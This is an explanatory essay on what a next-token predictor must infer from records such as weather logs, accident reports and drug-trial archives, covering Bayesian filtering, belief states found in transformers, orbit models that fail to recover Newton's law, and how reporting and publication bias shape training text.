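Predicting what the observer will write in a weather log is nearly the same as predicting what the thermometer will show, because the observer copies down the reading. The observer's concepts explain why the log has a column for temperature in degrees Celsius, to one decimal place, but not why the next reading is 12.4 rather than 9.8. A model given everything in the observer's mind at 13:00 would still have to predict the reading at 14:00.

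Patel suggested that in next-token prediction, a model already predicts what comes next and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world will respond to what the model does. Sutton's description fits a chatbot's reply well, but it doesn't fit a temperature in a training text, because no one chose that number as a good thing to say.

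Part of Sutton's point still applies to records. A weather log shows the order of events, but a model trained to predict it may be unable to predict what would happen if somebody intervened. Experimental reports contain more information about the effects of interventions, because the experimenters changed something and then described the result. So do the logs used to train Qwen-AgentWorld, which record how the environment responded after an agent acted. But in all these cases, the model learns from actions that someone or something else took.

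The best-known form of the objection is a thought experiment in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the messages so well that it can cut the cable and pose as one of the speakers.

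The octopus can do this undetected in small talk. Then a bear attacks the remaining islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words with things. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define as the relation between the form and what a speaker intends to communicate.

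Suppose that one of the islanders also telegraphs the temperature and air pressure every hour. After a few years, the octopus could find the daily cycle, the slow change of the seasons and the way temperature tends to move after a change in pressure, even if neither islander had ever looked for a pattern. It might then predict the next reading better than either of them. These regularities come from the air, and the islander sent them without having them in mind.

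Records are therefore a good answer to the claim that text can contain only what people have already thought, but they don't answer Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. The octopus doesn't know that the numbers measure warmth, and it wouldn't recognise a thermometer that sank to the sea floor. Real training text also describes thermometers, frost and winter coats, which connects the numbers to many more words, but Bender and Koller count those words as form too.

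Bender and Koller discuss a case that resembles a record. Programmers often publish their code with tests, which pair an input with the output that the program should give. A learner could conceivably get the meaning of a programming language from such pairs, they allow, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. They count this as partial grounding, meaning information beyond the form of the code. It is debatable whether a thermometer log provides something similar. The log pairs a time and place with the instrument's reading, but a learner needs some way to treat the pair as more than two strings.

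Benzon's objection still has some force, because people decide what to record. The doctors treating the new disease write "cough" and "fever" because medicine has taught them to look for these. If the earliest symptom is a slight change in how the patient's breath smells, and no doctor notes it, a model can find it only through its effects on the symptoms the doctors do note. The model learns more from the case histories than the doctors understood, but what it learns is still about the things they thought worth recording.

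### Whether training finds the inference

The last step of the argument, from what would lower the loss to what training produces, is the least secure. Kulveit agrees that human writers' ability doesn't limit how difficult the task can be. But he points out that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function rewards. People who try to predict winning lottery numbers would profit from succeeding, but they still fail. A predictor with limited resources does best by using them where each unit reduces the loss most.

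Yudkowsky imagines a person who makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a mind so powerful that, after hearing the first three, it gives "mongo" a probability of 20 percent. Kulveit expects that a realistic system, however intelligent, would use little of its capacity on strings like this. He says much the same about human errors. A model can often predict a systematic error by following the steps that led to it, but a random slip is as unpredictable as a lottery number. The observer who swaps two digits once in every 1,000 readings makes random slips, so a model can learn how often they happen but not when.

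Saving a bit on a temperature reading also lowers the loss no more than saving a bit on a comma. Another commenter, Ward A, observes that the loss treats all text alike, while people care about a very small part of it. Weather logs are a small fraction of the training text, so the diminishing returns that Hubinger and colleagues expect apply to the harder regularities in those logs too.

Finzi and colleagues tested how the amount of computation an inference requires affects whether a network learns it. In one experiment, a program applied a simple updating rule four times to a row of 32 random bits. The network saw the starting row with some of the bits hidden and had to predict the final row. To do this, it had to work out the hidden bits from the part of the final row it had already seen, a step the program never needed.

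The networks learned to do this, and their loss fell towards the lowest possible value. But the computation needed in training grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as if the network were testing every combination. Two hidden bits have four combinations, and ten have 1,024. If a record's outcome depends on many hidden details in a similarly complex way, training would probably not reach the lowest possible loss in a practical amount of time.

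A second experiment used a task that takes less computation to solve. The program generated sequences of 512 symbols in which the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it. Each sequence came with the table of these probabilities, with some entries missing. The program had the whole table, so it never had to estimate anything. The trained networks used the probabilities they were given and estimated the missing ones by counting which symbols had followed which so far. Their final loss matched the theoretical value for combining the two methods.

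This is the most direct evidence for the last step, because the network learned a kind of inference that the process generating its data did not use. But the setting was much simpler than a weather log. It had eight symbols, the missing probabilities stayed fixed throughout each sequence, and the network trained on no other data.

The order of a text affects how much inference a model has to learn. Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which the network could work out simply by tracking the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer which moves could have led to it. The second format was harder to predict, but after further training on new tasks, the networks that had started with it were clearly better than the others at judging which side had the advantage, and equally good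 at chess puzzles.

Many records also give the outcome first. A match report opens with the score and then describes the goals, and a paper's abstract often states the main finding before the reader gets to the methods. A model reading such a text from left to right has to predict the result with little help, and then predict details that are consistent with it. Tom Shlomi suggested, in reply to titotal's chess example, that if the training games name the winner before listing the moves, a good enough model might play better than the humans it learned from when its prompt states that its side will win. titotal was unconvinced, and thought the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

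Cao and Vempala come closest to a guarantee. They prove that if training minimises next-token loss, no checking program below a certain size can distinguish the model's text from real text by looking at *k* tokens at a time. The proof covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind most current language models, and assumes that training reaches the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. In practice, training adjusts the network in many small steps and may not reach that loss.

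The theorem also allows the model's running time to grow faster than exponentially with *k*, so it can be consistent with the difficulty of factoring. A small program can check two factors by multiplying them, and a model must find the right factors to pass that check, but the theorem allows enough time to search for them. Real language models have only a small, fixed amount of computation for each token.

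### What remains of the argument

One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thinks a better post would have asked whether human capabilities limit a future GPT, and answered no. That answer holds for records. The observer's skill at forecasting the weather doesn't affect the readings, so it doesn't limit how well a model can learn to predict them. None of the objections changes this. The encrypted game and the lottery show that a model can learn nothing further from some records and other texts, and the octopus shows that a model may predict well without knowing what the words refer to.

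The same reviewer wrote in 2024 that the question had become academic, because developers no longer trained models only to predict human text. The K2 Team's pretraining data, about two thirds of it synthetic, is a more recent example. When another model has generated a text, a model achieves the lowest loss by best predicting the model that generated it, and the text contains information about the world only where the generating model drew on records. The argument about records therefore applies to only part of modern training, and it doesn't establish how well a model will learn to predict even that part. The two experiments by Finzi and colleagues suggest that much depends on how much computation the inference requires, which nobody can calculate in advance for real weather, diseases and football matches.

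## What a predictor must infer, and how this differs from modelling the writer

A reading of 12.4 °C could come from a mild, settled afternoon or from the last hour before a cold front arrives. The two lead to very different readings at 15:00, and the log doesn't record which is happening. To predict the next entry well, a model has to infer this from the entries so far.

A model of a record has three parts. The hidden state is the unrecorded condition of the source process that determines what will probably come next, such as the position of a cold front or how tired each team is in a football match. The dynamics are the rules by which the hidden state changes, such as how fronts move and how players tire. The reporting channel turns what happens into text. A good predictor must account for all three, though it doesn't have to represent them separately.

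The standard procedure for combining them is called filtering. The predictor keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state. When a new entry arrives, the predictor updates the belief according to how well each state explains the entry. It then adjusts the belief to account for how the state may change before the next entry.

Write b(s) for the probability of state s before the entry x appears. The update is Bayes' rule,

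b(s | x) = b(s) P(x | s) / Σᵣ b(r) P(x | r),

where the sum runs over all possible states r. The push forward is

b′(t) = Σₛ b(s | x) P(t | s).

Here the dynamics P(t | s) give the probability that state s turns into state t. P(x | s), which includes the reporting channel, is the probability that state s leads to the entry x. Averaging P(x | t) over the new belief b′ gives the probability of each possible next entry.

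### A wet day in the log

Suppose the weather at a station has a wet regime and a dry regime, and stays in the same regime from one day to the next with probability 0.9. The observer writes one word a day. In the wet regime the word is "wet" with probability 0.8, and in the dry regime with probability 0.1. The regime never appears in the log.

Before the first entry, the two regimes are equally likely, so the probability of "wet" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Then the observer writes "wet". The probability of the wet regime rises to

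0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45 = 0.89.

The regime may change by tomorrow, which lowers this probability to 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.81. The probability that tomorrow's entry is "wet" is therefore 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.67. If the entry is "wet", the log loss is 0.58 bits, compared with 1.15 bits at the original probability of 0.45.

A second "wet" raises the probability of a third to 0.71. Even an endless run of wet days can't raise the probability of another above 0.72, because the regime may change overnight and the wet regime has some dry days.

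The order of the entries matters too. After "dry, wet" the probability that the next entry is "wet" is 0.57, and after "wet, dry" it is 0.44. A predictor that only counted wet days would give the same probability in both cases, and one that used only the latest entry would give the same probability after "dry, wet" as after "wet, wet".

Old entries gradually stop mattering. Without news, the belief moves a fifth of the way back towards even odds each day, so after ten days only about a tenth of an entry's effect remains. A predictor given only the last two weeks of this log will do almost as well as one given all of it.

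The probability of 0.8 depends on both how often it rains in the wet regime and how often the observer records it. It may rain on 80 percent of days, with an observer who never misses rain, or on 90 percent of days, with an observer who misses one rainy day in nine. If the rain rate in the dry regime is adjusted to match, both cases produce logs with the same statistics, so they can't be distinguished however long the log is. A model could predict the log as well as possible without distinguishing them, but the difference would affect its predictions if a more careful observer took over.

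The weather in this example has only two states, but the predictor's belief can take a different value after almost every sequence of entries. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) connects this with a general result from computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction. Predicting data typically takes a more complicated mechanism than generating it, because even a predictor that knows exactly how a process works has to infer which state the process is in. This gives an exact form to part of Yudkowsky's claim that prediction can be harder than writing, and it applies even to this two-state example.

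### The air and the writer

Filtering applies to writers as well as to observed events. A novelist's plans are a hidden state, and each chapter is evidence about them. The formulas are the same in both cases, but applying them requires different knowledge.

Suppose a pupil who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia writes an essay about the country. The best prediction of the capital in that essay is "Sydney", and a model that favours "Canberra" has a higher loss. An observer's opinions make no difference to a weather log, and only their habits, such as rounding, matter. A report of an election result depends on the voters' beliefs rather than the reporter's.

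A published proof shows intermediate steps that a model can copy, but a weather log contains only readings. Between 14:00 and 15:00, the ground warms, clouds pass and the air mixes, but the log records only 12.4 and then 11.8. The model has to predict the second reading in one step or work out intermediate steps that are missing from the log.

What counts as noise also depends on what is being modelled. The score of a football match is noise to a model of the reporter alone, while most of the reporter's choice between "beat" and "edge" is noise to a model of the match alone. Both add to log loss, as does some noise that neither kind of model can predict, such as a gust of wind that cools the thermometer for a minute.

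The amount of computation behind the text also differs. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that people may spend hours or days on a text, while a model has to predict each token in a fixed number of serial steps, which the post puts at about 200 for GPT-4. The difference is far greater for the atmosphere, where every parcel of air affects its neighbours at every moment. No model could reproduce all of those interactions for each token.

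A predictor needs to infer only the differences in the air that change the probabilities of later entries. The two regimes in the example therefore summarise an enormous number of arrangements of the air. How well such a summary works depends on the source. "Wet regime" is useful for predicting tomorrow's rain, but no summary of the plaintext is useful for predicting a hash, because changing one letter of the plaintext changes the whole hash.

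### When the outcome comes first

Filtering follows events in the order they happen, but many records give the outcome first. Tom Shlomi's chess example relied on this. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Shlomi argues that a model that only predicted each step of a process from the steps before it would end up no better than the process itself. When a text starts with the outcome, the model also has to reason backwards.

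Suppose an accident report opens with the crash and only later mentions the state of the road. If ice is present on 5 percent of journeys and makes a crash ten times as likely, the probability of ice once the report has mentioned a crash is about 34 percent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule again, this time to reason from an effect to its cause. As with bats and fevers, a model can learn the right probability just by counting.

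The same thing happens in the weather log. Suppose a weekly summary opens with the fact that Wednesday was wet, then lists the days in order from Monday. After "Monday: wet", the forward calculation gives Tuesday a 0.67 probability of being wet. Taking Wednesday into account raises it to 0.76, because wet days on both sides make it more likely that the wet regime lasted through Tuesday.

For a perfect predictor, the order doesn't change the total loss on the report, because the probability of a crash times the probability of ice given a crash equals the probability of ice times the probability of a crash given ice. The order changes only how much of the loss falls on each word. For a predictor with limited computation, the order can matter a great deal, as it did for the networks that could divide but not factor.

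Shlomi's most extreme example is a text that lists the output of a logical circuit before its input. As with products of primes, working back to the input may take far more computation than producing the output. A perfect predictor of such texts would be an NP oracle, an imaginary device that immediately solves any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Shlomi thought even a "GPT-9" would almost certainly not become one, because of the limits of training and architecture rather than the loss function. An accident report is much easier to predict, because crashes have fairly few common causes.

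### Belief states inside trained networks

Experiments can test whether trained networks do anything like filtering. Shai and colleagues quote Sutskever's remark about understanding the reality behind a token, and call the intuition natural but not formal. To test a precise version of it, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on text from hidden Markov models. These are processes like the two-regime weather, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces a token at each step. Because they had chosen the process, they could calculate the ideal belief after any sequence of tokens.

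One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the ideal beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern with ever finer detail. The researchers trained a network only to predict the next letter. They then fitted a linear formula to turn its activations, the 64 numbers computed at each position in its last layer, into the ideal beliefs. The formula reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal also appeared when the researchers fitted the formula to 20 percent of the data and applied it to the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence.

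Another process produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a network that kept only what it needed for the next token could discard the first bit, but it couldn't then predict the third. The trained network kept that information. Distances between its internal states closely matched the distances between ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less well, with an R² of 0.31. Training a network to predict one token at a time can therefore teach it to keep information that it will need only later.

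These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens, so they were far simpler than a weather log. The experiments also showed only that the beliefs were present, not that the networks updated them by Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) followed the computation in networks trained on the Mess3 family, from the intermediate states that attention builds to the final geometry, and compared each stage with ideal Bayesian updates. The idea of a belief state is much older than transformers. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) lists several fields that arrived at it independently and traces one line of work in reinforcement learning back to 1965.

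The small networks were trained on a single process. A language model usually has to infer both the rules and the current state of an unfamiliar process from its prompt. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested open language models, with no further training, on sequences from 234 such processes. As the prompt grew, the models' accuracy often approached that of a method given the true probabilities. It did so most reliably when the process was not very random and the influence of old states faded quickly. The paper measures this fading by the share of an old state's influence that survives each step, which is 0.8 for the two-regime weather. When the share was 0.95 or higher, the models took much longer to converge.

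The same researchers tested a language model on two real records of animal behaviour. In the first, seven mice saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to choose a side. Given more than 1,000 trials in its prompt, the language model predicted their choices with 86.2 percent accuracy. A model that neuroscientists had built for the task, with hidden states for the mouse's current strategy, reached 82.2 percent. In the second, rats had to learn which side was more likely to give a reward while the chances drifted at random. Longer prompts helped the language model only slightly, and it still did much worse than a specialised model.

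Accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether a language model keeps track of a hidden state or relies on which letters tend to follow the last few. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined the activations of six open models as they read 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers designed 30 of these for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them. Linear formulas recovered the beliefs an ideal predictor would hold about the hidden state from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

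The researchers also edited the activations to encode a different belief. The predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied, and editing in a random belief had no such effect. Still, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of an ideal predictor that sees just the last three to five letters.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude in a later paper, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, that language models don't perform optimal, step-by-step filtering. They compared twelve models with several known algorithms and examined the activations of one model, Qwen-3-1.7B. Weighted statistics of the last few observations explained its predictions best.

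They also found that a belief can be readable from activations that the model doesn't use. In the first layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, a formula could recover the belief from a slowly changing process, but replacing those activations didn't change the prediction as expected. In OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model that predicted poorly, the belief was also readable, but even replacing the model's entire activation at a given layer and position didn't steer the output.

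The two sets of results may be closer than their conclusions suggest. In the two-regime weather, the last several entries almost completely determine the ideal belief, so a formula could recover that belief quite accurately from the activations of a model that used only those entries. In a daily log of a region where droughts last for years, recent entries would be a much poorer substitute for the full history, because the hidden state changes slowly and each day provides little evidence about it.

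### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

A model may track the state of a process and still have the wrong dynamics. Planetary orbits are a good test, because astronomers could predict them long before anyone could explain them. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun.

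In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each token gave one coordinate of a planet or sun, rounded to one of 7,000 values. On new solar systems, the model predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was thousands of times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

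The researchers tested whether the model had also learned Newton's mechanics by looking at how it extrapolated from a little new information. They trained copies of it further on 100 small datasets, each containing values of a simple function of the planets' true positions, velocities and masses. If the model organised orbits by these quantities, it should have treated orbits in similar states similarly. Instead, it often made different predictions for similar states, and similar predictions for states that were very different.

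They then trained it to predict forces. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true force vectors, and the model estimated the rest poorly. In a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to describe the model's estimates. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, and three of those formulas didn't contain the distance from the sun. A simple method given the true state as input led to Newton's formula every time.

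The test is somewhat unfair to the model. The force depends on a planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so the positions reveal very little about it. The researchers partly made up for this by including two known forces from every test system in the training data, so that only the changing distance mattered within each system. A version of the test with two bodies of similar mass also produced a nonsensical formula.

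Vafa and colleagues studied networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move. Shai and colleagues' argument implies that a perfect predictor would need more information than this, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. Either these networks fell short of perfect prediction, or they held more information about the board than they used to reconstruct it.

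Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, with no indication that the numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. All three had surely read Newton's law many times in training, but they didn't recognise it in unlabelled numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now well out of date, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

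### Whether the record determines the law

Sometimes no model could find the right law, because the record fits more than one. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object moving in a perfect circle. A force that weakens with the square of the distance can produce this motion, and so can a force that grows in proportion to the distance, like that of a spring. If the two are equally strong on the circle, they produce the same position at every moment. Even an endless record without measurement error would not contain the one bit of information needed to tell them apart.

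Releasing the object from twice the distance distinguishes the two forces, because the spring-like force then accelerates it eight times as strongly as the inverse-square force. Yuan and Liu note a similar problem with instruments. If nobody knows how a sensor is calibrated, a change in the scale of the physical system can cancel a change in the sensor and leave every reading the same. In the same way, more days of the same log don't show whether the observer is missing rainy days.

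The orbit model's failure must have had another cause, because its training data were enough to tell the two laws apart. Most of the training orbits were ellipses with the sun off-centre, whereas a spring-like force produces ellipses centred on the sun.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace it to three training choices. One was rounding coordinates into 7,000 tokens. Each token starts training as a set of random numbers, so neighbouring positions are as unrelated as distant ones. In the finished model, a linear formula recovered a token's coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network can't calculate distances, let alone forces, without an accurate map of positions, and using fewer, coarser tokens made the map more accurate.

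Feeding the network exact coordinates removes the need to learn a map, but small errors build up when the network uses its own predictions as input. The simulated planet may then fall into the sun or fly off into space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network much more robust. With both changes, networks predicted orbits better than the best ones that used tokens.

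The remaining choice was how many past positions to give the network. With 100 positions, a linear formula recovered the shape of the ellipse from the activations with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. The researchers call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant choosing one from which the force could be recovered less accurately.

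The remedy depends on a simplification in the simulations by Liu and colleagues, where every sun pulls equally strongly. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its sun pulls. Because that strength is the same for every sun, the network can learn it during training. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the suns' masses varied by a factor of ten, so a network would need a third position to estimate the pull. A weather log leaves out much more than that, and limiting a model to the log's last two entries would discard most of the evidence about the hidden state.

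Kepler's ellipses also correctly describe a single planet circling a star. Their predictions would differ from those of Newton's law only if something new happened, such as a second heavy planet arriving or a spacecraft firing its engine. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network needs the underlying mechanism to cope with situations very unlike its training data, but they didn't test this.

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) applies a behavioural test to models that generate video. It counts a law as learned if the generated motion obeys it in cases the model hasn't seen, whatever the model computes internally. One model, Wan, trained only on computer-generated images of hanging lamps, made the lamp in a real photograph swing with the timing given by the equation of motion. Video models could also reproduce a nonlinear effect that accounted for only 0.74 percent of the squared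 displacement in training. But a model that had learned the law could still fail to make the lamp swing correctly when it had to infer the starting state from a single frame. Reproducing a law, inferring the current state and carrying that state forward were separate abilities.

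## How the choice of what gets written down distorts the record

A weather station logs a reading every hour, whatever the weather. Newspapers may run hundreds of stories about a plane crash but none about a safe landing. To predict such selective records, a model has to account for how people choose which events to write down, even if it predicts the events themselves well.

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In the camera account, it depends on where people point the camera.

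### The selection formula

Write f(e) for how often events of type e happen, and r(e) for the chance that such an event gets into the text. If each reported event gets one report, the share of the text about e is

T(e) = f(e) r(e) / Σᵢ f(i) r(i),

where the sum runs over all types of event i.

Suppose a million flights land safely in one year and one crashes, and reporters write about every crash but only one in a million safe flights. The year's news then contains one report of a safe flight and one of a crash. Half of the reports are about crashes, although only about one flight in a million crashed.

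Nobody could work out the crash rate from these two reports alone. They would look the same if there had been only a thousand safe flights and reporters had covered one in a thousand of them. The text determines only the product of f and r. Other text, such as an airport's table of departures, can separate the two factors by showing how many flights there were. Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights gives the reporting rate.

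If r is the same for every type of event, it cancels out of the formula, so a station that logs only every tenth day still records about the right share of wet days. Selection distorts the shares only when the chance of a report depends on what happened. For example, if United wins half of its matches and loses the rest, and newspapers cover every win but only half of the defeats, wins make up two thirds of the reported matches.

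### Murders, breaths and plane crashes

In research on language processing, the term "reporting bias" goes back to *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013), which concerns programs that collect general knowledge by counting statements in text. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

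Gordon and Van Durme also compared mentions of crashes with American accident statistics for 2006. The last column below divides one by the other.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

By this measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The figure is rough, because the web text also covers other years, other countries and fiction. The comparison also shows that r is often better understood as the average number of mentions per event, which can be far above 1.

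The paper gives two main reasons for the bias. People leave out what their readers already know, so they write about a blue pencil but rarely about a yellow one. They also write about what interests them. A scratch on someone's left arm may be less common than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone reports it.

If people mentioned whatever was rare, a model could correct for the bias by assuming the opposite of what it reads. In *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) expected writers to specify gender when it was surprising, as in "female carpenter", and tested this on 37 occupations. But they found almost no correlation between the imbalance of men and women in an occupation and how often people mentioned gender: 0.13 in 119 billion words from the forum Reddit, and −0.12 in Wikipedia. On Reddit, people mentioned either gender more often for occupations with more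 women, with a correlation of 0.49. Ju and colleagues had to take the real proportions of men and women from labour statistics, because a text that mentions only "a carpenter" doesn't reveal the carpenter's gender.

Text contains some indirect evidence of what is normal. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" suggests that people in crashes often are hurt. To predict the word "but" in such sentences, a model has to learn some of what the writer expected.

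### Complete and selected records

Station logs, league tables and price tapes (lists of every trade on an exchange) are nearly complete records. Their keepers follow a rule, set before anyone knows the outcome, to record every hour, every match or every trade. News stories, anecdotes and journal articles are selected records, because somebody usually decides whether an outcome is worth reporting after seeing it.

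A nearly complete record can still have gaps that depend on the outcome, for example if a thermometer tends to fail in the coldest storms. The entries can also be distorted. Rounding merges neighbouring values, and people who read a dial by eye tend to favour certain final digits, a habit known as digit preference. Suppose the true final digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, but an observer writes 0 in 40 percent of readings, 5 in 20 percent, and each of the other digits in 5 percent. A model that gives every digit the same probability has a loss of 3.3 bits on that digit. Learning the observer's habit lowers the loss to 2.7 bits without improving the model's knowledge of the air.

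News is much more selective. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes an earlier study of two American newspapers from 1975, which compared the deaths they reported with mortality statistics. The newspapers under-reported deaths from every form of disease and over-reported violent and catastrophic deaths. A model that learned causes of death only from such newspapers would greatly overestimate the share of deaths that are murders.

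### Antidepressant trials in two archives

Selection is harder to notice in journal articles, because each one may report its own experiment accurately. Publication bias is the tendency for some results, usually those that show an effect, to be published more readily than others. To measure it, researchers need a list of all the experiments, including the unpublished ones.

Such a list exists for drug trials in the United States. Companies that want to sell a drug register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, whatever they are. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of twelve antidepressants with what medical journals published about them.

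The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug had worked better than a placebo on the measure chosen in advance. Journals published 37 of these. The FDA had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of those, published 11 in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and published only 3 as not positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94 percent, appeared positive, compared with 51 percent of the trials in the FDA's files. The average effect of the drugs was also about a third larger in the journals than in the files.

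The selection formula explains the 22 missing trials, but not the 11 that changed from one type to the other on the way to publication. The reporting channel altered the content of those 11 records, as the weather observer does when swapping two digits. But these alterations nearly all favoured the drug, so collecting more articles wouldn't average them out. The same problem affects any model that forecasts published results, since it has to predict what journals print.

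### What log loss rewards

Suppose a model reads a journal article on one of these trials and has to predict whether the reported result is positive. Its average loss is 0.32 bits per trial if it gives a positive result a probability of 94 percent, and 0.97 bits if it uses the FDA's figure of 51 percent, which is closer to the truth about the drugs. Training therefore pushes the model towards the journals' figure.

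The 51 percent figure predicts the FDA's own files better. It gives a loss of 1 bit, compared with 2.03 bits for the journals' figure, because a model using the journals' figure assigns a low probability to the actual result in about half of the trials. A model trained on both kinds of document does best if it keeps both rates and uses the context to decide which one applies.

So a model lowers its log loss by reproducing reporting bias when records are selected, and by predicting the true frequencies when they are complete. One compact way to do both would be to store how often trials succeed and how each kind of publication selects them. But a model could also learn a separate, unconnected rate for each kind of document. It would then do worse on a topic that its training data covered only in the news, because it couldn't correct for the selection.

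Either way, the model needs to recognise the kind of document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's web address in front of it for most of training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then matched one trained the usual way while using 33 percent less data. Putting a suitable address, even an invented one, in front of a prompt could also change the model's behaviour. The addresses seem to have helped mainly by grouping documents by source, which is the kind of information a model needs to choose between the two rates. The researchers didn't test whether an address changes the model's estimate of how often something happens.

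### Whether larger models overcome the bias

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, then among the leading language models. They used American statistics to estimate how often a person breathes, eats, marries or gets arrested in a lifetime, and compared these frequencies with the probabilities the models gave to verbs after openings such as "The person is".

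The estimates from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa were all further from the real frequencies than simple word counts were. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 2.94 for the word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. The models did better than the counts on some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated the frequency of rare ones, such as dying. RoBERTa, trained on web text, overestimated newsworthy events such as murder and arrest.

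The test put the models at a disadvantage, because the prompt "The person is" doesn't call for an estimate of how often anything happens. A perfect predictor of text would give "breathing" a low probability there, since people rarely write it. But this can't fully explain the results, because the models overrepresented some rare events even more than the text did.

Shwartz and Choi also tried to use the indirect evidence in sentences like the one about Sally's crash. They had five models choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, with and without added "but" sentences. The added sentences lowered the accuracy of four of the five models. Models linked onions with watering eyes, for instance, but largely ignored the word "not".

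Colours allow a more direct test, because most people agree about them. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often 521 common objects have each of eleven colours. They compared the answers with text and with the predictions of 14 language models. The predictions matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgments. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the colour used most often with the object's name in the books was right 43.9 percent of the time, and the best language model, a version of RoBERTa, was right 42.9 percent of the time.

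The models in that study had at most about 1.5 billion parameters. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion on the same objects. Counting words in the books gave the right colour for 36.3 percent of all objects. Google's largest PaLM model, given five examples in its prompt, was right for 64.9 percent of all objects and 80.8 percent of those with one typical colour. As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, the correlation between its predictions and people's judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with the word counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60.

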